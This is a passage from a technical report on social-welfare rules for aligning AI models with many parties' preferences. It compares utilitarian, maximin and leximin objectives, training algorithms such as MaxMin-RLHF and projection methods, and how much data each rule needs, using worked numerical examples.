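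Halpern and colleagues note that response times may also indicate how strong a preference is. *ResponseRank* adds information about preference strength to the comparisons, but it still determines rewards only up to a constant.

A known zero point would remove the constant. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) considers noisy comparisons between pieces of behaviour, including an empty piece in which nothing happens. Since the empty piece has a total reward of zero, these comparisons determine the reward of every step. For an assistant, the nearest equivalent would be to ask whether a response is better than none. Each party would then have a zero, but the zeros need not match, since someone who can ring a doctor loses less from getting no response than someone who can't.

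Fang and colleagues propose separating strength from consistency by adding two yes-or-no labels to each response, one for whether its quality exceeds a lower threshold and one for whether it exceeds a higher threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 4 and 8, and party 1 puts a response above the lower one 84% of the time and above the higher one 16% of the time. On a normal curve, the thresholds are one standard deviation below and above the mean, so the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 2. If party 2's figures are 97.7% and 2.3%, the thresholds are two standard deviations from the mean, so the mean is still 6 but the standard deviation is 1. Comparisons alone could not have shown that party 2 is more consistent but no better off.

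We can compare the parties this way only if we assume that the thresholds mean the same to both. Fang and colleagues' experiments don't test this assumption, because their labels came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges. Brodkey and colleagues measure welfare by people's ratings of four coffees. They report a worst-group ratio of 1.08 for their method, which gives different groups different responses, against 1.28 for a method that treats everyone alike. When we average ratings within a group, we assume that two drinkers who give the same rating enjoy the coffee equally.

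The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the idea that utilities can be compared between people among the field's disputed assumptions. Ratings do not settle the dispute, because a party that grades strictly would look badly off, and maximin would then protect it. Asking whether a response answered the question would leave less room for differences in grading than asking whether it was good, but two people whose questions were both answered may still have gained very different amounts.

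## Turning each rule into one training objective

Once a developer has settled on a convention for the constants and scales, every party has a reward model on a common footing. Training still needs a single quantity to maximise, and the developer can combine the parties at two different points. As we saw, Park and colleagues combine the rewards for each response, while Zhong and colleagues combine the parties' values Vᵢ(π) for the whole policy. If the rule is the minimum, the two objectives are

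response level: E[minᵢ rᵢ(x, y)]

policy level: minᵢ E[rᵢ(x, y)] = minᵢ Vᵢ(π)

where E averages over the prompts x and the policy's responses y.

### Fairness before and after the draw

For the utilitarian rule the two approaches agree, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations:

(1/N) Σ Vᵢ(π) = (1/N) Σ E[rᵢ(x, y)] = E[(1/N) Σ rᵢ(x, y)]

For the minimum there is only an inequality. The lowest reward for a response is never more than party j's reward for it, so the expected lowest reward is never more than Vⱼ(π). This holds for every j, and therefore

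E[minᵢ rᵢ(x, y)] ≤ minᵢ Vᵢ(π)

The two sides are equal if the same party is worst off under every response the policy gives, but they can differ if the worst-off party changes from one response to another.

Example 2 is the two-party case from Zhong and colleagues, with the value of the compromise B lowered from 0.5 to 0.4. Each party makes up half of the population.

| Policy | Party 1 | Party 2 | Response-level minimum | Policy-level minimum |
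|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Always C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between A and C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Maximizing the response-level minimum selects B. Maximizing the policy-level minimum selects the coin toss, and no policy has a higher minimum because the two parties' values never add up to more than 1. The utilitarian rule ranks A, C and any mixture of them equally.

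If two equally common prompts both have these three responses, a policy can also give each party 0.5 without randomizing its answers, by answering A to one prompt and C to the other. So the policy-level minimum allows a system to side with one party on some subjects and with the other party elsewhere, as long as the totals balance.

Which objective is fairer depends on whether we judge the parties' prospects before the toss or their outcomes after it. Before the toss, both parties expect 0.5 from it and only 0.4 from B, so choosing B violates strong Pareto on the list of values. After the toss, one party has nothing. Diamond defends lotteries on the grounds that they give each person a fair chance, but that does little for someone who needed a usable answer and didn't get one.

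The toss is easier to defend for a person who asks hundreds of everyday questions, and so ends up close to the average reward, than for one who asks a single urgent medical question. If the party is a group, one member's good luck doesn't compensate another member for a bad answer. The claim that 0.5 beats 0.4 also assumes that people would accept a gamble whenever its average reward is higher, an assumption that comparisons between single responses don't test. The response-level minimum therefore seems safer where one bad answer can do lasting harm, and the policy-level minimum seems better where stakes are low and the same people keep coming back.

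The response-level objective is also easier to train on because it produces an ordinary reward function. At the policy level, the party with the lowest value can change as the policy changes, so no reward function fixed in advance expresses the objective directly.

### The utilitarian optimum with a penalty

Developers usually penalise the policy for moving away from the model they started with, π_ref. Write r̄ for the parties' average reward. For each prompt, the objective is then

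E[r̄(x, y)] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the expected value under π of log(π/π_ref), and τ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r̄(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Rearranging gives r̄ = τ log(π*/π_ref) + τ log Z(x), and substituting this into the objective turns it into

τ log Z(x) − τ KL(π ‖ π*)

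The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. In Example 1, if the starting model chooses P, Q and R equally often and τ = 1, the trained policy chooses P 76% of the time, R 14% and Q 10%.

The optimum has a second form that saves a lot of computation. Let πᵢ be the policy that training would produce for party i alone. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so for weights wᵢ that sum to 1,

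π*(y | x) ∝ Π πᵢ(y | x)^wᵢ

maximises the weighted average reward minus the penalty. Equal weights give the utilitarian policy. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, credit this formula to Shi and colleagues (2024). A developer who has trained one policy for each party can use it to produce the optimum for any set of weights without further training.

### The minimum as a weighted average

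The lowest entry of a list is also its smallest weighted average, since putting all the weight on the lowest entry gives the minimum and any other weights give at least as much. Maximin at the policy level therefore means solving the left-hand side of

max over π of min over w of Σ wᵢVᵢ(π) = min over w of max over π of Σ wᵢVᵢ(π)

The equality follows from John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which requires the objective to be linear in the weights and in the policy's probabilities, and the sets of possible weights and probabilities to be closed, bounded and convex. When the policy answers each prompt once, its value is linear in its response probabilities. In a task with several steps, value is not linear in the action probabilities, but it is linear in the state-action frequencies, meaning how often the policy reaches each state and takes each action there. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement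 Learning* (2023) shows that the set of achievable frequencies is the convex hull of the deterministic policies' frequencies, so the theorem still applies.

Let w* be weights that solve the right-hand side, which means they make the best achievable weighted average reward as low as possible. Every maximin policy maximises the single reward Σ wᵢ*rᵢ, but a policy that maximises this reward need not be maximin. In Example 2, w* is (½, ½), and under those weights A, C and every mixture of them tie at 0.5, but only the even mixture is maximin. The two sides can differ if the policy cannot randomise. In this example, if the policy must give one fixed response, the left-hand side is 0.4 and the right-hand side is still 0.5.

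In Example 1, putting all the weight on party 3 gives P a score of 1 and Q and R a score of 5 each. Putting up to 4/9 of the weight on party 2 and the rest on party 3 also solves the problem. Every solution gives party 1 zero weight, because any weight on party 1 would raise R's score above 5. Only party 1 values Q and R differently, so maximin training does not favor R over Q. Leximin chooses R in its later rounds.

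The penalty for moving away from the starting model breaks the tie, but differently from leximin. If the starting model chooses P, Q and R equally often and τ = 1, party 3 still gets all the weight, and the trained policy chooses Q and R 49.5% of the time each. It keeps choosing Q only because the starting model did, even though R is better for party 1 and no worse for anyone else.

With the penalty, finding the weights means minimising

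G(w) = τ E_x[log E_ref[exp(Σ wᵢrᵢ(x, y)/τ)]]

where E_ref averages over the starting model's responses. G is convex, and its slope in wᵢ is party i's value under the policy that is best for the current weights. To reduce G, the developer shifts weight from parties with high values to parties with low ones. Most of the algorithms below do some version of this.

### Why leximin takes several rounds

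No scalar score W that varies continuously with the parties' values can represent leximin, because it would produce a continuous ranking and, as we saw earlier, leximin's ranking is not continuous.

A discontinuous score can't represent leximin either. For every real number m, W(m, m + 2) would have to be greater than W(m, m + 1), which leaves a gap between them. Gaps for different values of m couldn't overlap, because leximin ranks any list with a higher lowest entry above any list with a lower one. Each gap would therefore contain a different rational number, but there are more real numbers than rational numbers.

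A developer can still compute the leximin policy by solving a sequence of linear programs. For an assistant that answers each prompt once, let q(x, y) be the probability that prompt x arrives and the policy gives response y. The q's must be non-negative, and for each prompt they must sum to that prompt's frequency. In tasks with several steps, the policy must also leave each state as often as it enters it. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) calls this the Bellman flow constraint. Such linear constraints define a polytope, as *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. Dividing each q(x, y) by the total for its prompt recovers the policy.

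The first program comes from Mandal and Gan (2022), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, and computes maximin:

maximise v, subject to Σ q(x, y) rᵢ(x, y) ≥ v for every party i

Leximin continues from there.

1. Solve the program and call the answer v₁.
2. For each party j, maximise Vⱼ while keeping every party at v₁ or above. If Vⱼ cannot rise above v₁, fix party j at v₁.
3. Maximise the lowest value among the remaining parties while holding the fixed parties at their levels, and test the remaining parties in the same way.
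4. Repeat until no party remains.

Each round fixes at least one party. Otherwise, each remaining party could rise above the current minimum under some policy that pushes no other party below it. Averaging the frequencies of these policies would then raise all the remaining parties above the minimum at once, so the minimum would not have been maximal. N parties therefore need at most N(N + 3)/2 linear programs, which is 9 for three parties and 65 for ten.

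In Example 1, the first program gives v₁ = 5. The tests show that neither party 2 nor party 3 can rise without pushing the other below 5 or using P, which would hurt party 3, so both stay at 5. Party 1 can rise to 6, so the second round maximises its value, which gives R. The tests matter because the solver may return Q in the first round, where all three parties have 5, and a developer who fixed everyone found at the minimum would then stop at Q.

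The procedure also depends on randomisation. Suppose Example 2 had only A and C and the policy had to choose one of them. The first minimum would be 0, and the tests would show that each party could rise to 1 under its favourite response, so no party would be fixed and the procedure would stall.

Leximin needs some tolerance when rewards are estimated. If a small error put party 3's reward for R at 4.99, exact leximin would switch to Q and party 1 would lose a full unit. Allowing the fixed parties to fall 0.01 below the first-round minimum restores R. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a similar tolerance, retaining every policy that comes within a set margin of the best for one objective before optimising the next. Its objectives have a fixed order of priority, whereas leximin's order depends on who is worst off.

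These programs are practical to solve when the responses come from a short list. For 1,000 prompts with eight candidate responses each, a program has 8,000 unknown frequencies. A language model can produce far too many responses to list, so its developers need methods that learn from samples.

### Training on the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, start with comparisons from users whose groups are unknown. The developer chooses the number of groups and begins with a reward model for each. The algorithm assigns every user to the group whose reward model best predicts that user's comparisons, refits each model to its assigned users, and repeats both steps until they settle. Policy training then alternates between two steps:

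1. Estimate each group's expected reward under the current policy and find the lowest.
2. Update the policy to increase that group's reward, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

The update uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far the policy moves at each step. Each update puts all the weight described above on one group, so a group's effective weight is the share of updates it receives.

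In Example 2, a policy that favours A leaves party 2 worst off, so the next update moves towards C. Once C becomes more likely than A, the updates move back towards A. Small steps keep the policy near the even mixture, while large ones can make it swing between the two responses. The algorithm returns the last policy, so the result depends on when the developer stops. The paper's main text doesn't prove how quickly the loop converges. In Example 1, party 1 is never strictly the worst off, so the updates need not use its rewards, and nothing pushes the policy from Q towards R.

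Mandal and Gan handle the swings by averaging over time. They treat the linear program as a game between a learner, who picks the policy, and an opponent, who picks the weights. In each episode, their algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. The learner picks a policy, using a method designed for rewards that change between episodes.
2. The opponent picks non-negative weights λᵢ, whose total may not exceed a fixed limit.
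3. The learner follows the policy for H steps and receives Σ λᵢrᵢ + (v*/H)(1 − Σ λᵢ) at each step, where v* is the maximin value or any upper bound on it.
4. The opponent learns how the parties' rewards compared with v* and adjusts the weights.

After T episodes with S states and A actions, the worst-off party's total falls short of the best possible total by at most about HS√(AT), up to logarithmic factors. The shortfall per episode shrinks like 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. The bound holds only if the number of parties is not too large compared with S²A.

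This guarantee concerns each party's total over all episodes. In Example 2, alternating between A and C would satisfy it perfectly, even though each episode leaves one party with nothing. Mandal and Gan have another algorithm for the stricter standard, which measures the minimum separately for each episode's policy. The algorithm keeps a set of plausible models of the environment, plans for the most favourable one, and updates the set after every episode. Its bound is larger by a factor of H.

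Both algorithms mainly address uncertainty about how actions lead to new states, and the main analysis treats the rewards as known. An assistant that answers a prompt once has no transitions to learn, but its rewards are uncertain. The bounds also grow with the number of possible actions, so they guarantee little when an action is an entire written response.

### Projecting onto a target

Xiong and Singh replace the search for weights with a geometric calculation. They treat objectives such as harmlessness and helpfulness much as this report treats parties. The developer chooses a target c, and the algorithm tries to bring every party's value, after subtracting the penalty, up to at least c:

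1. Start with some weights and find the best policy for that weighted average.
2. Compute each party's value, averaged over all the policies found so far.
3. Find the nearest list of values in which nobody is below c. For the maximin target, this means raising every lower entry to c and leaving the rest alone.
4. Set each party's new weight in proportion to its shortfall from c, find the best policy for those weights, and return to step 2.

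For example, if the averages are 3, 7 and 4 and c is 5, the shortfalls are 2, 0 and 1, so the new weights are ⅔, 0 and ⅓. The final policy is an even mixture of the policies found in all T rounds. Its distance from the target exceeds the smallest possible distance by an amount that shrinks like 1/√T, plus an error from limited data.

The developer has to set the target c without knowing the maximin value c* in advance. Xiong and Singh prove that the lowest value under their optimal policy is within (√N + 1)|c − c*| of c*. In Example 1, c* is 5. If we ignore the penalty and set c to 8, the policy closest to the target chooses P 19% of the time and R 81%, which leaves party 3 with 4.23. When the target is unreachable, the method minimises the sum of squared shortfalls, so it gives up some of party 3's value to help the other two. If the target is too low, the method may accept any policy that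 reaches it.

Xiong and Singh also need a convention for the constants. They assume that every objective has the same expected reward under a known base policy, which amounts to measuring gains over that policy.

Repeatedly solving a full training problem would take a lot of compute, so Xiong and Singh's practical version uses the product formula. It trains one policy for each objective with PPO, then computes new weights and combines the policies without further training. It averages the weights, rather than the values, across rounds. In their experiments, they used seven rounds and estimated each value from 100 training samples. Applying the formula token by token is an approximation, because normalising the probabilities at every token differs from normalising them over whole responses.

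Xiong and Singh also compared their projection method with training directly on a power mean of each response's rewards, with negative rewards replaced by zero. The projection method came closer to the target at all ten weight settings. They suspect that the direct method suffered because a reward replaced by zero gives the optimiser no direction for improvement. The comparison also favoured the projection method by design, because the score measured the policy's expected values, while the direct method optimises an objective defined on individual responses.

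In the 2026 version of their paper, Zhong and colleagues point to another way of reusing trained policies, in which Wang and colleagues (2025) combine policies already trained for different preferences. Zhong and colleagues' own algorithm uses deliberately low estimates of the parties' values, as a precaution against errors, and searches only deterministic policies. In a simulation with three prompts and nine responses to each, it searches all 729 such policies. With ten prompts there would be about 3.5 billion. Maximising the average avoids this growth when the rewards are known, because the developer can choose the best response to each prompt separately. Maximising the policy-level minimum links the prompts, because a gain on one can offset a loss on another. Allowing randomised policies turns the search back into a linear program.

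The table compares the costs for language models with N parties.

| Method | Training | Other work | If the developer changes the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response-level rewards, as in Park and colleagues | One run | N reward models score each response | Train again |
| Worst-off group, as in Chakraborty and colleagues | One run | Estimates of N values before each update | Train again |
| Full projection method of Xiong and Singh | One weighted-average problem per round | N values and a projection per round | Repeat the rounds |
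| Practical projection method of Xiong and Singh | One run per party | N models work together on each response | Recompute the weights without training |

### Approximating leximin in a single run

None of these training methods carries out leximin's later rounds. Doing that with language models could require replacing each linear program with a training run, so leximin for ten parties might take 65 runs.

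One cheaper option is generalised Gini welfare, which Mandal and Gan also study. It sorts the parties' values and gives the largest weight to the lowest. In Example 1, weights of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01 give P a score of 1.9, Q a score of 5 and R a score of 5.01, so R wins. Mandal and Gan's planning method becomes very slow as parties are added, because it includes a constraint for every possible ordering of them. When the environment is known, we can avoid listing the orderings. The weighted score is a combination of the sums of the k lowest values, and each of those sums equals

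max over t of [kt − Σ max(t − Vᵢ, 0)]

which a linear program can handle with a few extra variables for each party and each k.

We can also give party i a weight proportional to exp(αVᵢ(π)), with α negative, and recalculate the weights as the policy changes. We get these weights by applying Park and colleagues' exponential formula to the policy's values and taking the gradient. Every party keeps some weight, so party 1's preference for R over Q still counts.

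Choosing α involves a trade-off. In Example 1 without a penalty, α = −1 gives a policy that chooses P 5.5% of the time and R otherwise, which leaves party 3 with 4.78. At α = −10, party 3 gets 4.99. But when the policy chooses Q and R equally often, party 1's weight is 23% at α = −1 and 0.3% at α = −10. With so little weight on party 1, noise in the estimated values could easily hide the reason to prefer R.

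## Whether protecting the worst-off takes more data

All of these training methods rely on estimated values, and the estimates come from a limited number of comparisons. Zhong and colleagues argue that the choice of rule mainly determines which policy counts as best and has little effect on how hard the rewards are to learn. Their evidence is that they can prove the same bound for the utilitarian and maximin rules. It limits the suboptimality of the learned policy, meaning how far its welfare falls short of the best achievable welfare. Up to a constant factor, the bound is

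C* √[(r² + (d r² log d)/N + log(N/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of comparisons from each of the N parties, and d is the number of features. All the parties' rewards depend on the same r combinations of those features, with r much smaller than d. The bound fails with probability at most δ. C* is large when at least one party's comparisons provide little information about the responses the best policy would give.

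Two rules can have the same upper bound on error even if one needs less data than the other. If no party's estimated value is off by more than η, neither the average nor the minimum can be off by more than η, so the policy that looks best under either rule is within 2η of the true best. A bound on the largest error therefore covers both rules, even if the average is much more accurate. Zhong and colleagues also prove that every method has a worst-case error of at least order C*√(r/n), but they prove this only for Nash welfare. Their paper therefore leaves open whether the utilitarian rule needs less data.

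### Errors that cancel in an average

A simple calculation, which Zhong and colleagues don't make, suggests that protecting the worst-off takes more data. Suppose a policy is worth exactly 1 to each of 100 parties, and each estimate of that value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The errors partly cancel in the average, whose standard deviation is 0.1/√100, or 0.01. They don't cancel in the minimum, which is simply the lowest estimate. The lowest of 100 standard normal draws is about −2.51 on average, so we would expect the minimum to be near 0.75, an error of about 0.25. Shrinking that error to 0.01 would take about 630 times as much data from every party.

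The same reasoning gives rough sample sizes if we treat each answer as a measurement of a party's value with noise of standard deviation s, and the developer will accept an error of ε.

| Quantity | Answers per party | Total answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average | s²/(Nε²) | s²/ε² |
| Minimum, if all parties are equally well off | up to 2s² log N/ε² | up to 2Ns² log N/ε² |

As the number of parties grows, the average needs fewer answers from each of them, while the minimum needs slightly more.

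The minimum is hardest to estimate when all parties have equal values, because every party near the bottom is another chance for a low estimate. If one party is clearly worse off than the rest, the estimated minimum is just that party's estimate, which has an error of 0.1 and no bias. Noise can therefore make an equal policy look worse than it is and lead a developer to choose the wrong one. Suppose one policy gives all 100 parties 1, while another gives one party 0.8 and the others 2. Maximin should pick the equal policy. But its lowest estimate averages 0.75, against 0.8 for the unequal policy, and the developer picks the unequal one about 68% of the time.

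The errors cancel only if they are independent. If a flaw in the shared features makes everyone's estimate 0.05 too high, the average and the minimum will both be 0.05 too high. Zhong and colleagues fit all the parties' rewards jointly, so some of the errors in those rewards will be shared.

Their method also does not use the cancellation that does occur. It is pessimistic, meaning it scores each policy by the least favourable rewards still consistent with the data. For the utilitarian rule, it uses the least favourable rewards for every party at once. In the example with 100 equal parties, a margin of two standard deviations would subtract 0.2 from the average, although 0.02 would be enough. A utilitarian method with a joint margin for the average could be much less cautious.

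### Choosing whom to ask

So far every party has supplied the same number of answers. Multi-distribution learning theory addresses what a learner gains by choosing where to collect data as it goes. There are k sources of labelled examples, and the goal is one predictor whose highest error on any source is as low as possible. The difficulty depends on d, now the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the set of allowed predictors, which is the largest number of examples that those predictors can label in every possible way.

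The table gives the number of examples needed to get within ε of the best achievable error, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The last column uses d = 1,000, k = 100 and ε = 0.1.

| Goal | How the learner samples | Examples | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low average error | Equally from all sources | d/ε² | 100,000 |
| Low worst-case error | Fixed in advance | dk/ε² | 10,000,000 |
| Low worst-case error | Adaptively | (d + k)/ε² | 110,000 |

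Minimizing the average error takes about as much data as learning from one source, because the average error across sources is the error on an equal mixture of them. The other rates come from *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025). The rate for fixed sampling is the best known, but nobody has proved it optimal in general. When some predictor makes no errors, however, a learner with a fixed sampling plan needs about dk/ε examples, compared with (d + k)/ε for adaptive sampling.

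In this setting, protecting the worst-off takes 10% more data if the learner can choose whom to sample, and up to a hundred times more if it can't.

Blum, Haghtalab, Procaccia and Qiao introduced the error-free case in 2017. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022) reached the adaptive rate without assuming a perfect predictor, but their bound has the logarithm of the number of predictors in place of d, so it doesn't apply to infinite sets of predictors. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, removed that restriction and matched the best-known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) independently reaches nearly the same rate and concludes that learning from many distributions takes no more data than learning from one, which holds when k is not much larger than d.

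An example from Haghtalab and colleagues, with numbers filled in, shows where the saving comes from. Of 100 sources, one takes 1,000 examples to learn, ten take 100 each and the other 89 take 10 each, but the learner doesn't know which is which. A fixed plan must draw 1,000 from every source, or 100,000 in total. An adaptive learner can proceed in three rounds:

1. Draw 10 examples from every source, which is enough to learn the 89 easy ones and identify them (1,000 examples).
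2. Draw 100 from each of the 11 that remain, which leaves only the hardest (1,100 examples).
3. Draw 1,000 from the hardest source.

This takes 3,100 examples. A learner allowed only two rounds has to skip a step. It could, for instance, draw 1,000 examples from each of the 11 sources left after the first round, bringing the total to 12,000.

Each round of human feedback means going back to people and waiting for their answers, so the number of rounds matters. Without a perfect predictor, Zhang and colleagues' method takes about log(k)/ε² rounds, or 460 in the illustration. Haghtalab and colleagues reduce this to about √k, or 10, again ignoring logarithms. They also prove that the number of rounds must grow as a power of k in an abstract version of the problem that covers most existing methods. Doing much better would therefore take a new kind of algorithm.

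### What carries over to comparisons

A comparison can serve as a labelled example, with the prompt and two responses as the input and the preferred response as the label, and each party can serve as a source of examples. But the theorems concern one predictor shared by all the sources, which here would be a single reward model. If party 1 always prefers response A to C and party 2 always prefers C to A, any shared predictor is wrong at least half the time for one of them. The guarantee is relative to the best shared predictor, so random guessing would satisfy it on this pair of responses.

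Learning a separate reward model for each party removes that problem but loses the main saving. With 1,000 features and 100 parties, there are 100,000 weights to learn, and if the parties' preferences are unrelated, one party's answers don't help estimate another's weights, no matter who is asked. Shared structure can restore much of the saving. If everyone's rewards depend on the same three combinations of features, there are about 3,000 weights for the combinations, which all parties help to estimate, and three more for each party, or about 3,300 in all. Each party still has to supply enough comparisons to estimate its own three weights.

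A second difference is that a labelled example tests every predictor at once, whereas a comparison between A and C gives no direct evidence about a policy that would answer B. The worst-off party may therefore need comparisons of different responses as well as more comparisons. A developer could test the current policy's responses with each party and collect more data from the party for which it does worst, but none of these theorems covers that procedure, and Zhong and colleagues' fixed dataset rules it out.

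Zhang and colleagues' result also depends on randomisation. They show that a learner needs far more samples if it must output a single deterministic predictor from the original set. This benefit of randomising is separate from the one in Example 2.

### When the worst-off group is small

Zhong and colleagues say that their results still hold for parties of unequal size if n is the number of comparisons from the smallest party. For maximin, that choice of n may be about right. Suppose 99 parties supply 10,000 answers each and one supplies 100, and each answer has noise of standard deviation 1. The small party's estimate then has an error of about 0.1. If that party is the worst off, the minimum has the same error. The average across parties has an error of 0.0014, about 70 times smaller.

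The average is accurate here because the small party makes up only 1% of it, not because the developer knows any more about what that party wants. A utilitarian policy could serve that party badly by mistake and still have almost no suboptimality. The utilitarian rule therefore needs less data partly because it gives small parties little weight, which is what its critics object to.

Pessimism can also make maximin favour the wrong party. Suppose the 99 large parties each have a value of 1 and the small party has 1.1. Subtracting two standard deviations gives the large parties 0.98 and the small one 0.9, so maximin treats the best-off party as the worst-off because it has the least data. This may be a sensible precaution against the developer's ignorance, but that is a different aim from helping the worst-off party.

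Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, try to solve the small-group problem by sharing data across groups. In Chakraborty and colleagues' MaxMin-RLHF, the error of each group's reward model shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from that group. Mukherjee and colleagues instead write each group's reward weights as Bwᵤ, where the matrix B holds K traits common to all groups and wᵤ measures how much each trait matters to group u. Every group's comparisons help to estimate B.

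Their main theorem states that MaxMin-RLHF is suboptimal in learning shared traits. If the two methods lead to different policies for group u, then with high probability

SubOptᵤ(separate) − SubOptᵤ(shared) ≥ ρ ξᵤ − 2ηκ

SubOptᵤ measures the loss to group u compared with its own best policy, so the theorem concerns how well each method learns one group's preferences, not the final maximin policy. ρ is the frequency of the rarest prompt, and η shrinks with the square root of the total number of comparisons. κ reflects how well those comparisons cover the responses of the separately trained policy. For each allowed reward model, every prompt has a smallest reward gap between two responses. ξᵤ is the largest of these gaps across prompts, for the allowed model where that value is lowest. If ξᵤ is positive, separate learning is worse once there is enough data.

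As printed, though, ξᵤ is always zero, because the allowed models include B = 0, which gives every response the same reward. The right-hand side is then never positive, so the theorem doesn't show which method is better. The lemma behind it also contains an error. It implies that every group's estimate improves with the total number of comparisons, regardless of how many come from that group. This can't be right for a group with no comparisons, since nothing in the data would determine its wᵤ. In the proof in the extended version of Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), one step uses a single error vector for all groups, although each group has its own.

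According to the sample-complexity theorem, getting within ε of the best maximin value takes a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε², as with a single reward model. Identifying the worst-off group takes an additional number that grows roughly like 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the difference in entropy between two groups' ideal policies (those that training would produce for each group alone). Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, and the theorem relies on a claim that the worst-off group is the one whose ideal policy has the highest entropy. Example 1 contradicts that claim. Party 3's ideal policy has the highest entropy because party 3 likes Q and R equally. Adding 10 to all of party 3's rewards leaves its ideal policy unchanged but makes it the best-off party under every policy.

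A developer doesn't need to identify the worst-off group precisely. If two groups have identical preferences, Δ is zero and the bound is infinite, but confusing the two does no harm. As we saw, if every group's estimate is within η of the truth, the loss is at most 2η, whatever the gaps between groups.

The case for sharing data is stronger than these proofs. Zhong and colleagues' bound has one term that falls as parties are added and another that depends only on each party's own comparisons, as one would expect if the parties share some structure. But they assume that the parties' preferences vary substantially along every shared direction. If only one party in 100 cares about some trait, that trait contributes very little to the overall variation, and the assumption nearly fails. The guarantee for sharing data is therefore weakest for a small group with unusual preferences.

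### Why exact leximin has no guarantee

Enough data from every party ensures a small loss under maximin, but not necessarily under leximin, because of the jumps in leximin's ranking described earlier. Suppose one policy is worth (1, 5) to two parties and another is worth (1, 2). Leximin picks the first. If the estimates put party 1's value for the second policy at 1.0001, leximin switches to that policy and party 2 loses 3. With independent, symmetric errors, this happens half the time, however many questions party 1 has answered.

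A better method can't solve this. In a second case, the other policy is worth (1 + h, 2), so leximin should pick it. If party 1 gives n answers about that policy, with noise of standard deviation 1, and h is 0.1/√n, the data look almost the same in both cases, so the probability that a method picks a given policy can differ by at most 4 percentage points between them. A method that is right 95% of the time in the original case is therefore wrong at least 91% of the time in the second. Such an h exists for every n, so no amount of data is enough for all problems.

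Maximin avoids the difficulty because it counts (1, 5) and (1, 2) as equally good. Choosing (1, 2) has zero suboptimality under maximin even though party 2 loses 3, so a maximin guarantee does not protect party 2 here.

Computer scientists have proposed approximate versions of leximin, mainly for problems too hard to solve exactly. *Leximin Approximation* (Hartman et al., 2023) allows both proportional and fixed errors. In the version with a fixed error ε, a policy is acceptable unless some other policy is at least as good at every rank up to a certain point and better by more than ε at the next. Hartman and colleagues show that a solver with error ε in each round can produce such a policy, however many parties there are.

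This definition handles errors by the solver better than errors in the estimated values. If the estimates for two policies are (1, 5) and (1.0001, 2), it accepts both, since the first is slightly worse at the lowest rank. A developer could still pick the second, and party 2 would lose the same 3 units. Handling estimation errors requires some tolerance at the lower ranks too, like the 0.01 margin used earlier for Example 1.

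Suppose every estimate is within η of the truth. The developer keeps all policies whose estimated minimum is within τ of the highest, where τ is at least 2η, and picks the one with the highest estimated second-lowest value. The exact leximin policy is always kept, because errors can put its estimated minimum at most 2η below the highest. The chosen policy's true second-lowest value is therefore at most 2η below that of exact leximin, and its true minimum is at most τ + 2η below the best. With two parties, these bounds give the uniform guarantee that exact leximin lacks.

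The tolerance has three costs:

- The worst-off party can lose up to τ + 2η so that others gain. When the others gain a lot, many people would count this as an improvement on exact leximin.
- The guarantee doesn't extend to the third rank. Given (1, 2, 9) and (0.99, 5, 5), a tolerance of 0.02 leads to the second list, whose highest value is 4 lower.
- The choice can depend on a policy that the developer rejects. With a tolerance of 0.1 and policies worth (1, 2), (0.92, 5) and (0.84, 8), the rule picks (0.92, 5). If (1, 2) is no longer available, it picks (0.84, 8). Like minimising the largest regret, this violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

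Park and colleagues' exponential formula is another stable substitute. At any finite α, it changes by no more than the largest error in the values, and the errors still partly cancel. For the 100 parties with a value of 1 and errors of 0.1, the expected estimate is about 0.995 at α = −1 and 0.95 at α = −10, compared with 0.75 for the minimum. Estimating the formula takes more data as it approaches maximin.

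## What ordinary training on pooled feedback maximises

The rules discussed so far all require the developer to know which party gave which answer. In ordinary training, developers discard that information. They fit one reward model to everyone's pooled comparisons and train the policy on it, so the fitting procedure determines how much each person counts.

### Why votes are not rewards

Suppose each person follows the Bradley-Terry model with rewards of their own. For any two responses to a prompt, the pooled data reveal the share of answers that favour the first:

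P(y beats y′) = average over i of σ(rᵢ(y) − rᵢ(y′))

Pooled training averages over answers, so a group that supplies twice as many comparisons gets twice the weight. The utilitarian rule instead averages the gaps rᵢ(y) − rᵢ(y′). Because the choice probability σ(rᵢ(y) − rᵢ(y′)) levels off at 1, a person who already picks y almost every time adds almost no support for y in the pooled average by preferring it more strongly.

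Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, illustrate the problem with an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users prefer to leave the information out, by a gap of 1, and 20% want it included, by a gap of 10. Including it is better on average by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But the share of answers in favour of leaving it out is

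0.8 σ(1) + 0.2 σ(−10) ≈ 0.585

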